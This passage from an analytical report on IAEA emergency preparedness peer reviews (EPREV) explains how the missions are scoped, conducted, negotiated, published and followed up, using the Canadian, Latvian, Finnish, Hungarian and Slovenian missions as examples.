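The team also does not review the country's general disaster planning, except the parts the country would use in a nuclear or radiological emergency.

Four other kinds of review cover most of what is missing. The IAEA runs the IRRS, the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) and the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The fourth belongs to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), a private body that plant operators founded in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, to inspect one another.

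| Review | What it covers | Who invites it | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRRS | The nuclear regulator and the laws behind it, including how it oversees operators' emergency arrangements on the site | The government | The government and the IAEA, which encourages publication |
| OSART | How a nuclear power plant is run, including its own emergency preparations | The government, for a particular plant | The government, the plant and the IAEA at first; usually the public later, unless the government objects |
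| IPPAS | Protection of nuclear and other radioactive material and facilities against theft and sabotage | The government | The government and the IAEA; some governments publish edited versions |
| WANO peer review | How a nuclear power plant is run, including its own emergency preparations | The operator, as part of its WANO membership | The operator and WANO |

These reviews cover closely related subjects in several areas. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) limit the emergency module to operators' on-site arrangements, so a government that also wants advice on off-site response has to invite a second mission, as Latvia did. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the Republic of Latvia*, the country's radiation safety authority received an IRRS follow-up team in October 2024, with emergency preparedness in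 its scope. The authority hosted its EPREV about a year later.

IPPAS teams may interview some of the same people as an EPREV team. On Finland's third IPPAS mission, reviewers met officials from the interior and defence ministries, customs, the border guard, the police and the intelligence service. They also observed security at a reactor and a hospital laboratory, according to World Nuclear News' *Finland has reinforced its nuclear security regime, says IAEA*. Police may therefore have to explain to an IPPAS team how they would stop an attack on a plant, and to an EPREV team how they would close the roads after one.

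None of the four is mainly meant to judge how a whole country coped with a real emergency. The standard requires governments to analyse such events themselves, but a government that wants a foreign opinion on its response has to request a different kind of mission, as the UAE did after the Barakah incident. A drone had hit an electrical generator outside the plant's inner perimeter, according to Gulf News' *IAEA commends UAE emergency response at Barakah plant* (2026). The advisory mission praised the response and recommended making critical infrastructure more reliable and improving coordination. Such evidence is valuable because nobody staged the event for the reviewers, but the government again decided whether to invite them.

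### A reactor accident, from the alarm to the evacuation

Suppose a reactor loses its cooling at midnight and will start releasing radioactive material at 4 a.m. The authorities need three hours to evacuate the zone nearest the plant, so they have to begin by 1 a.m.

The sample terms for an EPREV exclude the reactor's emergency procedures and the protection of staff on the site. An OSART or WANO team would examine how well the operators follow those procedures to try to restore cooling when alarms sound in the control room.

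The shift manager then has to classify the emergency. GSR Part 7 requires the operator to have emergency classes tied in advance to instrument readings and other conditions staff can observe. The most serious class is a "general emergency", which calls for action to protect people outside the plant, if necessary before any release. OSART and WANO reviewers can check whether the staff know the thresholds, and an IRRS team can check how the regulator oversees them. An EPREV team mainly checks whether the authorities outside the plant understand the classes and have a plan for each one.

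Next, the plant notifies an off-site contact point, which must be available at all hours and able to immediately reach the person who decides on evacuation. This link connects the plant with the public authorities, so an EPREV covers it. An OSART team would see the plant's end of it.

Only an EPREV fully covers the next two steps, the decision and the evacuation. Reviewers can ask who has the authority to order an evacuation at night, and whether that person may act on the plant's declaration without waiting for radiation measurements. They can also ask how the police, bus drivers and hospitals would find out, and what would happen to patients who are too ill to move.

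Several organisations share the last step, informing the public. In the IAEA's matrix of responsibilities, the government, the regulator, the operator and the national and local response organisations must all give people clear and consistent information. An EPREV team can check whether they have agreed on how to coordinate their statements. An IRRS team would look at the regulator's part, and a plant review would cover the operator's.

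If the government has invited only an EPREV, the reviewers may correctly report that the authorities have a sound plan to evacuate the zone within three hours of a call, but nobody from outside has examined how soon the call would come. If the shift manager takes ninety minutes to recognise and declare a general emergency, the last evacuees will leave the zone at half past four, half an hour after the release begins.

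An OSART mission alone has the opposite weakness, because the plant might declare the emergency within ten minutes but reach a duty officer who has no power to order anything. An IRRS mission alone could establish that the regulator requires good plans from the operator, but not that the district has buses for an evacuation. An IPPAS mission alone would help prevent sabotage from causing the accident, but would not examine the evacuation.

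Inviting all of these missions would close most of the gaps, but they will probably come in different years, and each may find its own part of the response satisfactory without anyone checking how long the whole response takes. An EPREV team can read reports from earlier IAEA missions if those missions' confidentiality rules allow it, but it can read WANO's reports only if the operator releases them. Reviewers could time the whole response in one night by watching a joint exercise that started in the control room and ended with buses leaving the district, but the host and the IAEA would have to agree to this at the preparatory meeting.

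## Carrying out the review and agreeing the findings

In the IAEA's sample schedule for a ten-day mission, reviewers spend less than half the time gathering evidence and about as long writing the report and discussing it with the host.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The team meets for training and compares first impressions |
| 1 | Entrance meeting in the morning; interviews and site visits start in the afternoon |
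| 2–5 | Interviews and site visits |
| 6 | The team writes |
| 7 | The team finishes a preliminary draft and gives it to the host at 4 p.m. |
| 8 | The host sends written comments by noon, and the two sides discuss them in the afternoon |
| 9 | The team finalises the draft, then its leader and the IAEA coordinator agree the summary and press release with the host |
| 10 | Exit meeting, delivery of the agreed draft and any press conference |

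If day 1 is a Monday, the team writes over the weekend, when few officials would be available for interviews, and holds the exit meeting on the Wednesday of the following week. The missions to Latvia in October 2025 and Finland in August and September 2026 both began on a Monday and ended on a Wednesday.

### The first two days

On day 0 the IAEA coordinator gives the reviewers refresher training, which is meant to keep missions consistent. Each reviewer then presents the problems they noticed in the host's documents, and the team divides up the subjects and the writing. The host's coordinator normally observes, and so learns which weaknesses the reviewers suspect before they have interviewed anyone. This can save time, because the host's coordinator can look for a missing document overnight, but it also gives an organisation time to rehearse its answers.

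At the entrance meeting, the team meets senior people from the organisations under review. The meeting lasts two hours and forty minutes in the sample agenda, with half of that time given to the host's presentations. A minister or agency head who attends can show junior staff that they are allowed to speak frankly.

In the afternoon the team can split up. Some reviewers might concentrate on the government and the regulator while others talk to rescue services and plant operators. The IAEA warns that nobody can cover a subject such as coordination alone, because it involves every organisation, so several reviewers will ask different organisations about the same requirement. This overlap helps them find misunderstandings. For example, if the regulator thinks the police will close the roads and the police think the army will, the reviewers can find out when they compare notes that evening.

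### Documents, interviews and visits

A national plan might give the duty officer at a regional rescue centre the power to order people indoors at any hour. A reviewer can read the plan and the law behind it, ask the officer what she would do if the plant rang at three in the morning, and visit the centre to check the telephone, duty roster and written procedure. If the documents, her answer and the visit are consistent, the arrangement exists and at least one officer understands it. The reviewer still doesn't know how quickly she would act, or whether her colleague on the next shift would do the same.

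The reviewer should treat the interview as a conversation. The IAEA writes in its guidelines that interviews "are not interrogations", and it described EPREV missions as "not audits or inspections" in a press release about a mission to Nigeria. Reviewers can tell officials how other countries have met a requirement, and officials can ask for advice. The IAEA discourages prepared presentations in interviews, which makes sense because they let the host choose the subject and use up the time.

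Reviewers normally take notes and do not record the conversation, because the IAEA thinks a recording would make officials uncomfortable and less open. This is probably true, especially when an official criticises another ministry. But without a recording, the team has no exact record if the official later denies the remark. The guidelines do not require reviewers to confirm what they hear with a second source, although the team is supposed to discuss unclear or inconsistent information every evening.

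On a site visit, reviewers can inspect equipment, watch training and talk to the staff who would use the equipment and training. The IAEA does not count a visit to administrative offices as a site visit. Reviewers must explain the purpose of each visit beforehand, and they see only some of the sites. Canada had 19 power reactors at four sites, according to the Government of Canada's *Intergovernmental forum concludes that Canada is well prepared to respond* (2020), and the EPREV team met staff from two of the plants.

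### What reviewers miss without an exercise

The IAEA accepts that an exercise can be a very effective way to see emergency organisations at work, but it discourages exercises that the two sides did not agree on at the preparatory meeting.

It is sensible to rule out last-minute exercises. The reviewers would have to cancel interviews that the host had arranged weeks earlier, and an exercise that officials put together in a few days would probably be too easy. But the meeting takes place months before the mission. If nobody proposes an exercise at the meeting, the team will probably never see the host's organisations working together under pressure. It can't find out, for example, whether two command centres are working from different maps.

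The IAEA's *Peer Appraisal of the Arrangements in Canada Regarding Preparedness and Response* reports on a June 2019 mission in which the team relied on documents, interviews and site visits. It describes operations centres that can receive a plant operator's notification at any hour and have backup communications. It gives the operators' objective of notifying the authorities within 15 minutes, but not how long any notification had taken.

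Reviewers can still learn from exercises that the host has already held. After a 2018 exercise, the province of New Brunswick drew up a table of which areas to sample for contamination first, how many samples to take and what equipment to use. The following year, the EPREV team noted this and found that Canada had never held an exercise in which an attack on a plant was still under way when radioactive material escaped. So without watching an exercise, a team can spot a scenario that nobody has practised, but it can't judge how well people would perform.

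### The time available for each requirement

The standard team has eight members, including the leader and the IAEA coordinator, and the sample schedule sets aside half of day 1 and all of days 2 to 5 for interviews and visits. That gives the team roughly 36 person-days to examine a country's arrangements.

8 people × 4.5 days = 36 person-days

36 person-days ÷ 25 requirements = 1.44 person-days per requirement

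Each requirement gets about a day and a half of one person's time, for example to find out whether a whole country can treat contaminated casualties. This estimate is based on the mission giving all 25 requirements equal attention, the team members working separately, and nobody travelling. Including the weeks of reading before the mission would raise it.

The least realistic assumption is that all eight people gather evidence full time. The leader has to deal with senior officials, and the coordinator spends part of each day merging the sections that reviewers wrote the night before. The six reviewers have 27 person-days, or about 1.1 per requirement. If they interview in pairs, with one asking questions and the other taking notes, a pair has about half a day for each requirement.

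Travel reduces this further. Finland's Olkiluoto plant is 270 kilometres from Helsinki. If four reviewers drove there and back in a day, at three hours each way, they would lose 24 working hours between them, or three of the 27 person-days.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, for two reasons. One conversation with a fire chief can cover warning, evacuation, protective equipment and training, so the team does not need 25 separate investigations. The IAEA can also send more people. The team that reviewed Canada had 11 members, and nine people spent 12 days in Hungary. On the sample schedule, 11 people would have almost 50 person-days in the field, about two for each requirement.

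However, the Canadian team had more to do, because it reviewed two provinces with separate emergency systems and took over the emergency module of an IRRS mission due that September. Two person-days is enough time to establish whether a plan exists, read the important parts and question the people responsible for it, but not to test whether those people could carry it out.

### The three kinds of finding

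The IAEA sorts the team's findings into three kinds:

| Finding | When the team makes one | Set wording | Example from Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | An arrangement is inconsistent with GSR Part 7 | "should" | The government should develop a detailed strategy for monitoring radiation |
| Suggestion | The state partly meets a requirement but does not fully follow the safety guides, or it meets the requirement and could still make a tangible improvement | "should consider" | New Brunswick should consider a comprehensive hazard assessment |
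| Good practice | An arrangement goes beyond the standards and is worth copying elsewhere | None | New Brunswick's volunteer wardens, who deliver iodine tablets and identify neighbours who would need help to evacuate |

Each recommendation and suggestion must name the party responsible, and the report must document the basis for it. Reviewers must not propose a solution, or even a process for finding one.

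Under this rule, a recommendation can be little more than a restatement of the standard. GSR Part 7 requires a country's hazard assessment to take account of the threats identified for nuclear security, such as sabotage. Canada's provincial emergency plans did not do so explicitly, and the team's first recommendation was that the government should ensure they did. The recommendation identified the gap but not how other countries had closed it. Officials may have heard that in the interviews, but it is not in the published report.

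Reviewers sometimes come close to breaking the rule. In their second recommendation, they told Canadian plant operators to review the instrument readings and other signs they use to trigger an emergency response. This is more useful to an engineer than a general instruction to be consistent, and it seems harmless.

The Canadian report contains six recommendations, six suggestions and five good practices, and it opens with a warning not to compare such numbers between countries. The warning is justified because missions differ in scope and one recommendation can cover several problems. One of the five good practices, completing a detailed self-assessment and sharing it with other EPRIMS users, also has little to do with responding to an accident.

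### From a requirement to a recommendation

The team's sixth recommendation to Canada concerns the end of an emergency, when the government has to declare it over and move to long-term recovery. If the government has not settled beforehand who makes that decision and on what grounds, it may lift restrictions too early or keep them for months without good reason. GSR Part 7 therefore requires the government to ensure that "arrangements are in place for the termination" of an emergency (paragraph 5.100).

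The reviewers compared this requirement with the Canadian plans. Ontario's plan covered in general terms who had the authority to end an emergency, but neither Ontario's plan nor New Brunswick's set out the process or criteria for doing so. A national document on recovery was still a draft. The team therefore made the observation that neither the federal government nor the provinces had detailed arrangements.

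The team then recommended that the government develop "detailed arrangements to terminate" an emergency, including criteria and procedures for a formal decision. It did not specify a radiation level or say who should sign the declaration. In *Canada's response*, the Government of Canada committed to documenting such arrangements.

The evidence for this finding is strong because anyone with the two provincial plans can confirm that the criteria are missing. Choosing a recommendation over a suggestion took more judgement. Since Ontario already had some guidance, a more lenient team might have made a suggestion on the grounds that the country partly met the requirement. The report labels the grounds for this recommendation "Basis for suggestion", which may be a typing error or left over from a draft in which the finding was weaker.

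The wording also leaves it unclear who should act. In Canada the provinces lead the response outside a nuclear plant, so "the government" could mean the federal government, the two provincial governments or all three. This seems to fall short of the IAEA's rule that a recommendation must clearly identify the responsible party.

Another finding looks too mild for the evidence. GSR Part 7 states that a country's medical arrangements "shall include" the designation of staff trained to treat radiation injuries. The team found that Ontario, which had 18 of Canada's 19 power reactors, had not designated any. By the IAEA's definitions, this gap seems to warrant a recommendation, but the report makes only a suggestion, that Ontario "should consider" designating them. Ontario replied that it would review its arrangements and consider the suggestion.

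The report doesn't explain this choice. Canada's health department runs courses on radiation injuries for hospital staff, so the reviewers may have concluded that Ontario had trained people and only lacked a list of them. Canada also did not respond weakly to every suggestion. When the team suggested that it revise its arrangements for emergencies that begin with an attack, the government said it would do so and hold exercises to test them.

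### How the team and the host agree on the text

The reviewers and the host start negotiating the findings long before there is a draft. The IAEA encourages reviewers to try out possible findings on officials during interviews, because it wants early agreement. Each evening the team meets for up to an hour to discuss what it has seen and agree findings in outline. Under one part of the guidelines, the host's coordinator "may attend" these meetings as an observer, while another part lists attendance among the coordinator's duties. The guidelines do not mention any daily session that excludes the host, though reviewers can presumably talk privately at other times.

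The short timetable helps justify giving the host this much access. In the sample schedule, the host receives the preliminary draft at 4 p.m. and must return comments by noon the next day. In those twenty hours, the coordinator has to consult every organisation in the report, often about a text in a foreign language. That would hardly be possible if officials were seeing the findings for the first time.

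The team leader decides disagreements among reviewers, and decides how to proceed when reviewers have a fundamental disagreement with an official. The host therefore has no formal veto over a finding. The guidelines also provide no way for a reviewer or the host to record a dissent in the report.

The findings become final at the exit meeting. The IAEA then edits the text and sends the host a final draft within four weeks, but neither side may add or remove a finding. This is a useful safeguard because a ministry that objects to an embarrassing recommendation has to make its case during the mission and cannot spend the next three months lobbying to have it deleted.

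The host's involvement almost certainly makes the report more accurate. Reviewers have a few days to understand a system that its own officials may find confusing. In Canada, they noticed a federal document whose diagram put ministers in charge of emergency planning but whose text put committees in charge. Officials can clear up such a discrepancy in minutes. Without them, reviewers could mistake bad drafting for a real conflict over who is in charge.

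Agreeing the findings with officials probably also makes the government more likely to act. Nobody can penalise a state that ignores an EPREV, so a finding that its officials reject may have no effect. An official who helped to get the wording right will find it harder to tell a minister that the reviewers misunderstood.

Reviewers may weaken their findings to reach this agreement. A host could persuade them to turn a recommendation into a suggestion or to leave out the name of a failing agency. After depending on the host for transport, documents and explanations for a week, reviewers may find it hard to refuse, particularly if they hope to work with the host again. The host also knows its own system far better than they do, so they may not be able to tell a factual correction from an excuse.

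An outsider can't measure how often this happens, because the published report contains only the agreed text. Even the puzzling suggestion about Ontario's doctors may have been a suggestion from the start. The IAEA could help by publishing the host's written comments alongside the report. This would take little effort, although officials might then save their strongest objections for the meeting.

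Not every host official wants a softer report. The coordinator often comes from a radiation safety agency that wants outside support in its dealings with other ministries. Involving the host could therefore lead to sharper criticism of the agency's budget, or of those ministries, than the reviewers would have made alone.

The host's self-assessment also limits what reviewers discover for themselves. According to the Canadian report, the government already knew about most of the areas that needed improvement because it had identified them in its self-assessment. This may mean that Canada had assessed itself honestly and thoroughly. But a team that starts from the host's list of weaknesses, and has a day or two for each requirement, is more likely to confirm that list than to find a problem that nobody in the country has noticed.

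### Latvia, October 2025

Latvia's mission ran from 20 to 29 October 2025. Genaro Rodrigo Salinas Mariaca of the United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator led six people, including experts from Bulgaria, Finland, Indonesia and Portugal. According to the Latvian news report *Latvia Not Prepared for Nuclear Catastrophe* (BB.LV, 2025), they interviewed staff from ten organisations, including the climate and agriculture ministries, the ambulance and fire services, a university hospital and a food safety institute. Neither BB.LV nor Nuclear Engineering International mentions a visit to the country's radioactive waste store, 30 kilometres from Riga.

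The team praised the Radiation Safety Centre, the agency that hosted it, for leading the country's preparations despite a shortage of staff. It also approved of Latvia's channels for warning the public and its plans for psychological counselling. Its main advice, as Nuclear Engineering International reported it, was to:

- bring national regulations into line with international standards
- set up a national coordinating mechanism covering all the response organisations
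- give the new Crisis Management Centre a place in the national system
- assess hazards according to the standards
- set radiation levels for protective action and dose guidance for emergency workers, and plan how to register volunteers
- arrange to monitor food and the environment during an emergency, and set criteria for ending one

Some of this was already under way. The Radiation Safety Centre told World Nuclear News that before the mission it had drafted a government regulation to replace rules from 2003, and that it would use the experts' advice to improve the draft.

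The two accounts differ most on staffing. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the team "emphasized the importance of ensuring" that organisations had enough qualified people. BB.LV wrote that the experts had pointed to a lack of qualified specialists at the centre and elsewhere. BB.LV's blunter account came from the State Environmental Service, the centre's parent body, which would benefit if the government paid for more specialists. BB.LV's headline went further than either account, since nothing in the article shows that the experts had declared Latvia unprepared.

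### Finland, August and September 2026

Reviewing Finland, which has five power reactors, was a much larger job. The mission lasted from 24 August to 2 September 2026. Olivier Isnard, a deputy director at the French nuclear safety authority, led experts from Argentina, Austria, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Slovenia and South Africa. STUK, the Finnish radiation authority, said in *The first international assessment of Finland's radiation emergency preparedness* (2026) that the team would gather information until 1 September, the day before the mission ended. If so, the reviewers were still gathering information when, under the sample schedule, they would have been finalising the report.

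The reviewers interviewed government authorities, national and regional police and rescue services, and local officials. They visited the Olkiluoto plant. World Nuclear News reported that they also visited the Loviisa plant, but according to Nuclear Engineering International they reviewed the off-site arrangements for it. They also saw food safety laboratories, the Helsinki rescue department, a civil defence shelter and a hospital centre that trains staff to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies.

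The team praised the hospital's plan for training staff to handle contaminated patients. It also praised a national mechanism through which public authorities, companies and voluntary organisations keep essential services running in a crisis. It advised Finland to:

- establish a national coordinating mechanism for its preparations
- write a national radiation emergency plan that sets out who does what at each stage of a response
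- pass legislation on the radioactive waste that decontamination would produce
- improve the protection of the public and emergency workers, communication with the public, and the use of foreign help
- increase laboratory capacity for testing food, water and environmental samples

The final report is due in late November 2026 on the IAEA's normal timetable. The published summaries of the Finnish and Latvian missions do not make clear which points are recommendations and which are suggestions. The wording of a press release is a poor guide to this. After the Canadian mission, the IAEA announced three "suggestions", about protective actions, monitoring and the end of an emergency, but the report lists all three as recommendations.

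### The advice that both countries received

GSR Part 7 requires a national coordinating mechanism, through which organisations settle overlapping or conflicting responsibilities before an emergency. For example, if the fire service and the environment agency both expect to measure contamination in a town, they can use the mechanism to decide which of them will do it. Finland's mechanism for keeping essential services running may bring many of the same people together, but the team evidently did not think it served this purpose.

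The standard does not prescribe one kind of body. Canada relies on a committee of federal organisations, another that includes the provinces and territories, and working groups. The reviewers examined this system in detail and called it "complex and distributed", but judged it sufficient. A state can therefore pass with such a system if its organisations can show that they use it to settle their differences.

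The two teams gave strikingly similar advice, although Latvia has no power reactors and Finland has five. Coordination may well be a common weakness, because no single ministry is responsible for it. Weak coordination is also easy to find in a short review, since reviewers need only ask each organisation who settles disagreements and compare the answers.

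## Publishing the report, acting on it and checking again

The host government has an agreed draft of the report before the reviewers leave, and the findings don't change after that. On the IAEA's normal timetable, the report becomes public about six months after the mission, unless the host government blocks publication.

### The timetable after the mission

Finland's EPREV ended on 2 September 2026. If both sides use all the time that the IAEA allows in its guidelines, the remaining steps fall on these dates:

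| Step | Time allowed | Date for Finland |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA sends the edited final draft | 4 weeks after the mission | 30 September 2026 |
| Host returns comments | 4 weeks after that | 28 October 2026 |
| IAEA sends the final report | 4 weeks after that | 25 November 2026 |
| Host sends its action plan to the IAEA | 2 months after the final report | 25 January 2027 |
| IAEA publishes the report, unless the host objects | 90 days after the final report | 23 February 2027 |
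| Follow-up mission | 2 to 4 years after the mission | September 2028 to September 2030 |

The action plan is due four weeks before the report comes out, so officials should have an answer ready by the time journalists can ask about a weakness.

Finland's report does not appear to be public as of early December 2026, and on this timetable it would not be expected yet. The government will probably allow its publication. The full report of a 2022 review of Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, is public, and a follow-up team checked progress in November 2026. STUK will also publish the follow-up report on its website, according to its press release of 2 December, *IAEA:n arvio* (2026).

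Reports can come out after the default date, as Canada's did. Its mission ended on 13 June 2019, so the default publication date was 4 December. The report came out eleven weeks later, on 19 February 2020, according to the Government of Canada. The government doesn't seem to have been hiding it, because World Nuclear News reported straight after the mission that it planned to publish in early 2020. The government also used the time to prepare an action plan, which it announced the same day the report came out.

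A less willing host could use the same loose deadlines to delay the process. The guidelines set no consequence for missing a date, and a government that returns its comments late also delays the final report and the start of the 90-day period.

### How a host can stop publication

The report first goes only to the authorities concerned, its contributors and the responsible IAEA staff. After 90 days the IAEA publishes the full text on its website, unless the host has asked it in writing not to. The host can also ask the IAEA to keep only the sensitive parts restricted.

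This default favours openness because the report is published if the ministry does nothing. To suppress it, officials have to get a letter approved and sent, and somebody in the government may object. But the host doesn't have to give a reason, and the guidelines don't limit how long the restriction lasts or require the IAEA to announce it. A neighbouring government that can't find a report has no way of knowing whether the host blocked it or the final text is late.

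Canada's EPREV report is public, but it is hard to say how many others are. The IAEA's online calendar of missions has a column for reports, but in August 2025 the list of recent missions went back only to December 2024 and included no EPREV missions. One of the twelve missions listed, a follow-up review of Spain's regulator, had a report to download. The other eleven hosts had not necessarily objected to publication, since several of those missions had ended too recently for a report to be due.

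### What a press release leaves out

Outsiders have to rely on a press release until the report is published, or permanently if the host blocks publication. Finland's 2022 regulatory review shows how much a press release leaves out, because anyone can compare it with the full report.

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Finland* (2022) contains 16 recommendations and 13 suggestions. The IAEA's press release (2022) condensed them into eight bullet points without marking which were recommendations. In one of the eight, the IAEA asked the government to strengthen "coordination between organizations in emergency preparedness and response", which is advice nearly every country could use.

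The full report explains what was wrong. In the first phase of an emergency, the rescue services are in charge and STUK advises them. Once the rescue services step back, no organisation has clear responsibility for coordinating the others. The authorities exchange information through an electronic system called KRIVAT, but some that might need STUK's data do not use the system. Finland also had no specific arrangements for coordinating what different authorities would tell the public in a radiation emergency. An official in Stockholm or Tallinn could use these details, but not the bullet point, to work out whom to call in the third week of an accident.

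The release also left out the team's recommendation that the government implement a national strategy for measuring radiation in an emergency, so that all the organisations that take and analyse samples would work together.

Press releases also quote officials, who tend to claim more than the reviewers found. When Canada published its report, Rumina Velshi, then head of the country's nuclear regulator, said the mission had "confirmed" that her organisation was prepared to respond to a nuclear emergency. The reviewers had not watched it respond to an emergency, even in an exercise. Canadians could check her claim against the full report that day, which isn't possible when a country publishes only a press release.

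### The action plan

The host's action plan lists every recommendation and suggestion, along with the government's planned action for each, the target date, the responsible organisation, the current status and the evidence that will show the work is complete.

Much of the plan may exist before the reviewers arrive, because the host sends a draft, based on its self-assessment, with the other advance documents. The IAEA's target is for hosts to have already identified 75 per cent of the problems that lead to recommendations. If a host meets this target, only a quarter of the recommendations need a new entry in the plan.

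The choice of evidence matters most. The IAEA calls the column where it is entered "evidence and means of verification", though the host chooses and supplies the evidence. The IAEA's examples are a revised plan, new equipment, and an exercise that the host has held and evaluated. These differ greatly in what they can show. Finland's reviewers, for instance, asked for a national radiation emergency plan. The government could enter the adopted plan as its evidence, which would show that an arrangement exists. The results of a national exercise based on the plan would show whether people can follow it, but an exercise would cost more and might embarrass someone.

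The IAEA receives the action plan "for information only". It can offer help, and the host can ask for it, but the agency does not approve or reject the plan. A government could therefore meet the formal requirement by promising to "consider options" by 2030. The guidelines are inconsistent about progress reports. One passage has the host report at least once a year, while another only suggests an annual report.

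The rule on default publication covers the mission report but not the action plan. Without the plan, outsiders don't know what the government promised to do about the reviewers' criticisms or by when, so they cannot hold it to a deadline. Canada helped its public by publishing a response to the findings.

The IAEA measures results against targets for each mission, which include completing every action before the follow-up visit and having no earlier findings recur in later missions. To check whether the actions are complete, it relies on the host's own progress report and the host's entries in EPRIMS. The guidelines do not provide for publishing the scores.

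### The follow-up mission

Outsiders return to check what the host has done only during the follow-up mission. Under the sample terms of reference, the host agrees in advance to request one between two and four years after the first mission. The IAEA does not send a team without that request, and the guidelines contain no penalty for failing to make it.

Preparations for the follow-up mission resemble those for the first but take less work. The host updates its self-assessment and sends documents to support its claims of progress. The preparatory meeting can take place by video in about four hours. A smaller team then comes for at least five days, including time to write its report.

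The follow-up cannot go beyond the scope of the first mission. In Canada, for example, the returning team could look only at emergencies at nuclear power plants, not at how the country would deal with a stolen radiotherapy source. Reviewers may report a new problem they notice within the original scope, but finding new problems is not the purpose of the visit.

The guidelines call for site visits only when reviewers need to see a place to judge whether an improvement is adequate. This makes sense for a missing regulation, because the team can read the new one anywhere, but less sense when the host says it has trained ambulance crews. Practice varies. The IAEA reported that the follow-up team in Hungary visited the disaster management directorate, a plant that sterilises food packaging with radiation, and two emergency operations centres. For Canada, it reported only that the team met officials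 and plant operators in Ottawa.

The IAEA and the host decide when to hold a follow-up mission based on progress with the action plan. This avoids sending six experts for a week when nothing has changed. But it also lets a government that has done nothing put off the visit, perhaps indefinitely, while one that has done a lot has good reason to invite the team back. Published follow-ups will therefore make host states look more diligent than they are on average.

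### How reviewers close a finding

For each recommendation and suggestion, the follow-up team chooses one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | The reviewers' judgement | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The host has not made enough progress towards the standards | The gap still existed, though the host may have done part of the work |
| Closed on completed actions | The host now meets the standards | The missing arrangement existed by the time of the visit |
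| Closed on "progress made and confidence in effective completion" | The host will meet the standards soon if it keeps going | The gap still existed, but the reviewers expected the host to close it |
| Closed as no longer relevant | The host's circumstances or the standards have changed | Nothing about whether the host fixed the original problem |

Closure on completed actions is the strongest result, but it usually concerns arrangements, not capability.

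Closure on confidence relies on a prediction that the work will be finished, but nobody has to check whether it was, because the IAEA's process ends with the follow-up report. If a ministry loses its budget or the one official keen on the work a month after the team leaves, the finding will still count as closed. The next outside check would be another full EPREV, which the government would again have to request.

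Still, the category is well justified, because some gaps take longer than four years to close, and reviewers need a way to distinguish a government that has nearly finished from one that has ignored the gaps. In 2022 Finland was rewriting its nuclear energy law and expected to enact the new version in 2027. By late 2026 it had reformed the legislation, and the IAEA's follow-up team praised the reform. Reviewers visiting in 2025 would have found only a bill, but they would have been right to trust the government to finish.

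The total number of closed findings can be misleading. If a country has 12 findings, reviewers might close six because the country has completed the work, four because they expect it to, and one because the standards have changed, leaving one open. The government could then truthfully announce that 11 of the 12 findings, or 92 per cent, are closed, even though it has finished the work on only six. A useful follow-up report would give the number of findings in each category.

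### Canada, Hungary and Slovenia

Counts would be the simplest way to compare how these three hosts responded, but the published summaries hardly contain any.

| Country | First mission | Follow-up | Findings opened | Findings closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | June 2019, nuclear power plants only | June 2023 | 6 recommendations and 6 suggestions | No figure in the press release |
| Hungary | 2016 | 2022 | No figure in the press release | No figure in the press release |
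| Slovenia | 2017, full scope | Undated in the European Nuclear Society's summary | No figure in the summary | No figure in the summary |

The two follow-ups with known dates both missed the four-year limit. Canada's began four years and 13 days after its first mission ended, a negligible delay. Hungary's came about six years after its first mission, which took place before the IAEA published its current guidelines, and the pandemic probably delayed the return visit. Even so, after six years the officials interviewed during the first mission may have retired.

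Canada's response to some of the findings can be traced. In 2019 the team recommended a detailed strategy for monitoring radiation after an accident. The federal government set up a working group with the provinces and territories, and Health Canada, the health ministry, began developing software to help organisations make the best use of their monitoring equipment. In 2023 the IAEA praised the software, but it was still under development and depended on questionnaires that too few organisations had completed. Canada had made real progress in four years but had not finished the work. The recommendation therefore looks like a candidate for closure on confidence, although the IAEA's press release does not include the team's classification.

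The recommendation on ending an emergency went much the same way. The first team had asked for criteria and a formal procedure. The second encouraged all organisations to distinguish more clearly between ending their own response and declaring the whole emergency over. A fire brigade can go home while a ban on local milk remains in force, so people need to know which has ended. The advice suggests that Canada had put something in writing but that not every organisation had understood it.

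The 2019 team wanted Canada to define who would manage radioactive waste, such as contaminated soil and rubbish, outside a plant. Peter Elder, a vice-president of the nuclear regulator, cited the "formalizing" of a working group among the country's achievements. A working group may be the right way to settle the matter, but formalizing one does not determine who will remove the soil. World Nuclear News' *Canada bolsters emergency preparedness and response* (2023) presents the old and new advice together. Overall, it seems that the government took the review seriously and was still working on several of its main findings four years later.

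Hungary's results look better at first, but some subjects came up again in 2022. Dijkens, the team leader, said that year that the country had "addressed the recommendations" of the first mission. It had written annual and long-term training programmes for emergency workers and published a strategy for protecting people in an emergency. However, the IAEA had reported in 2016 that medical staff needed more training in diagnosing the symptoms of radiation exposure, and in 2022 the team suggested making general practitioners more aware of those symptoms.

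The two teams may have found different gaps. Hungary could have trained its hospital doctors after 2016 but not its family doctors, in which case the second team was asking for the next step. Either way, both teams had good reason to raise the subject, because a patient who has handled a lost radioactive source will probably go to a family doctor first. In Goiânia, doctors initially mistook the victims' symptoms for other illnesses.

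The 2022 team also asked Hungary to finish checking its national nuclear emergency plan against the IAEA's standards. The 2016 team had advised Hungary to continue bringing its arrangements into line with the new standards, so this work had apparently gone on for six years. Dijkens could still be right that Hungary had addressed every recommendation, since "addressed" includes work still in progress.

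Slovenia offers the closest match between a finding and a later change. In 2017 reviewers saw a need for all the response organisations to coordinate more closely and plan together. By the follow-up, the country had revised its national emergency response plan with all the organisations concerned, according to the European Nuclear Society. It had also extended its radiation monitoring programme and its exercises. The society's summary lists only strengths, so it doesn't show what remained undone.

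### Finland's coordination problem in 2022 and 2026

Two IAEA teams told Finland to improve coordination between its emergency organisations, four years apart. The 2022 team had come to review the regulator. It reached the subject by examining what STUK would do in an emergency, and found that STUK's partners lacked a common plan. The EPREV team gave similar advice in September 2026. Nuclear Engineering International has the fuller account of its wording, which can be set beside the 2022 report:

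| Subject | 2022 regulatory review | 2026 EPREV |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing together beforehand | No organisation is clearly responsible for coordinated planning | Set up a national coordinating mechanism |
| Early phase of an emergency | Rescue services are in charge; the main criticism concerns later phases | Strengthen coordination |
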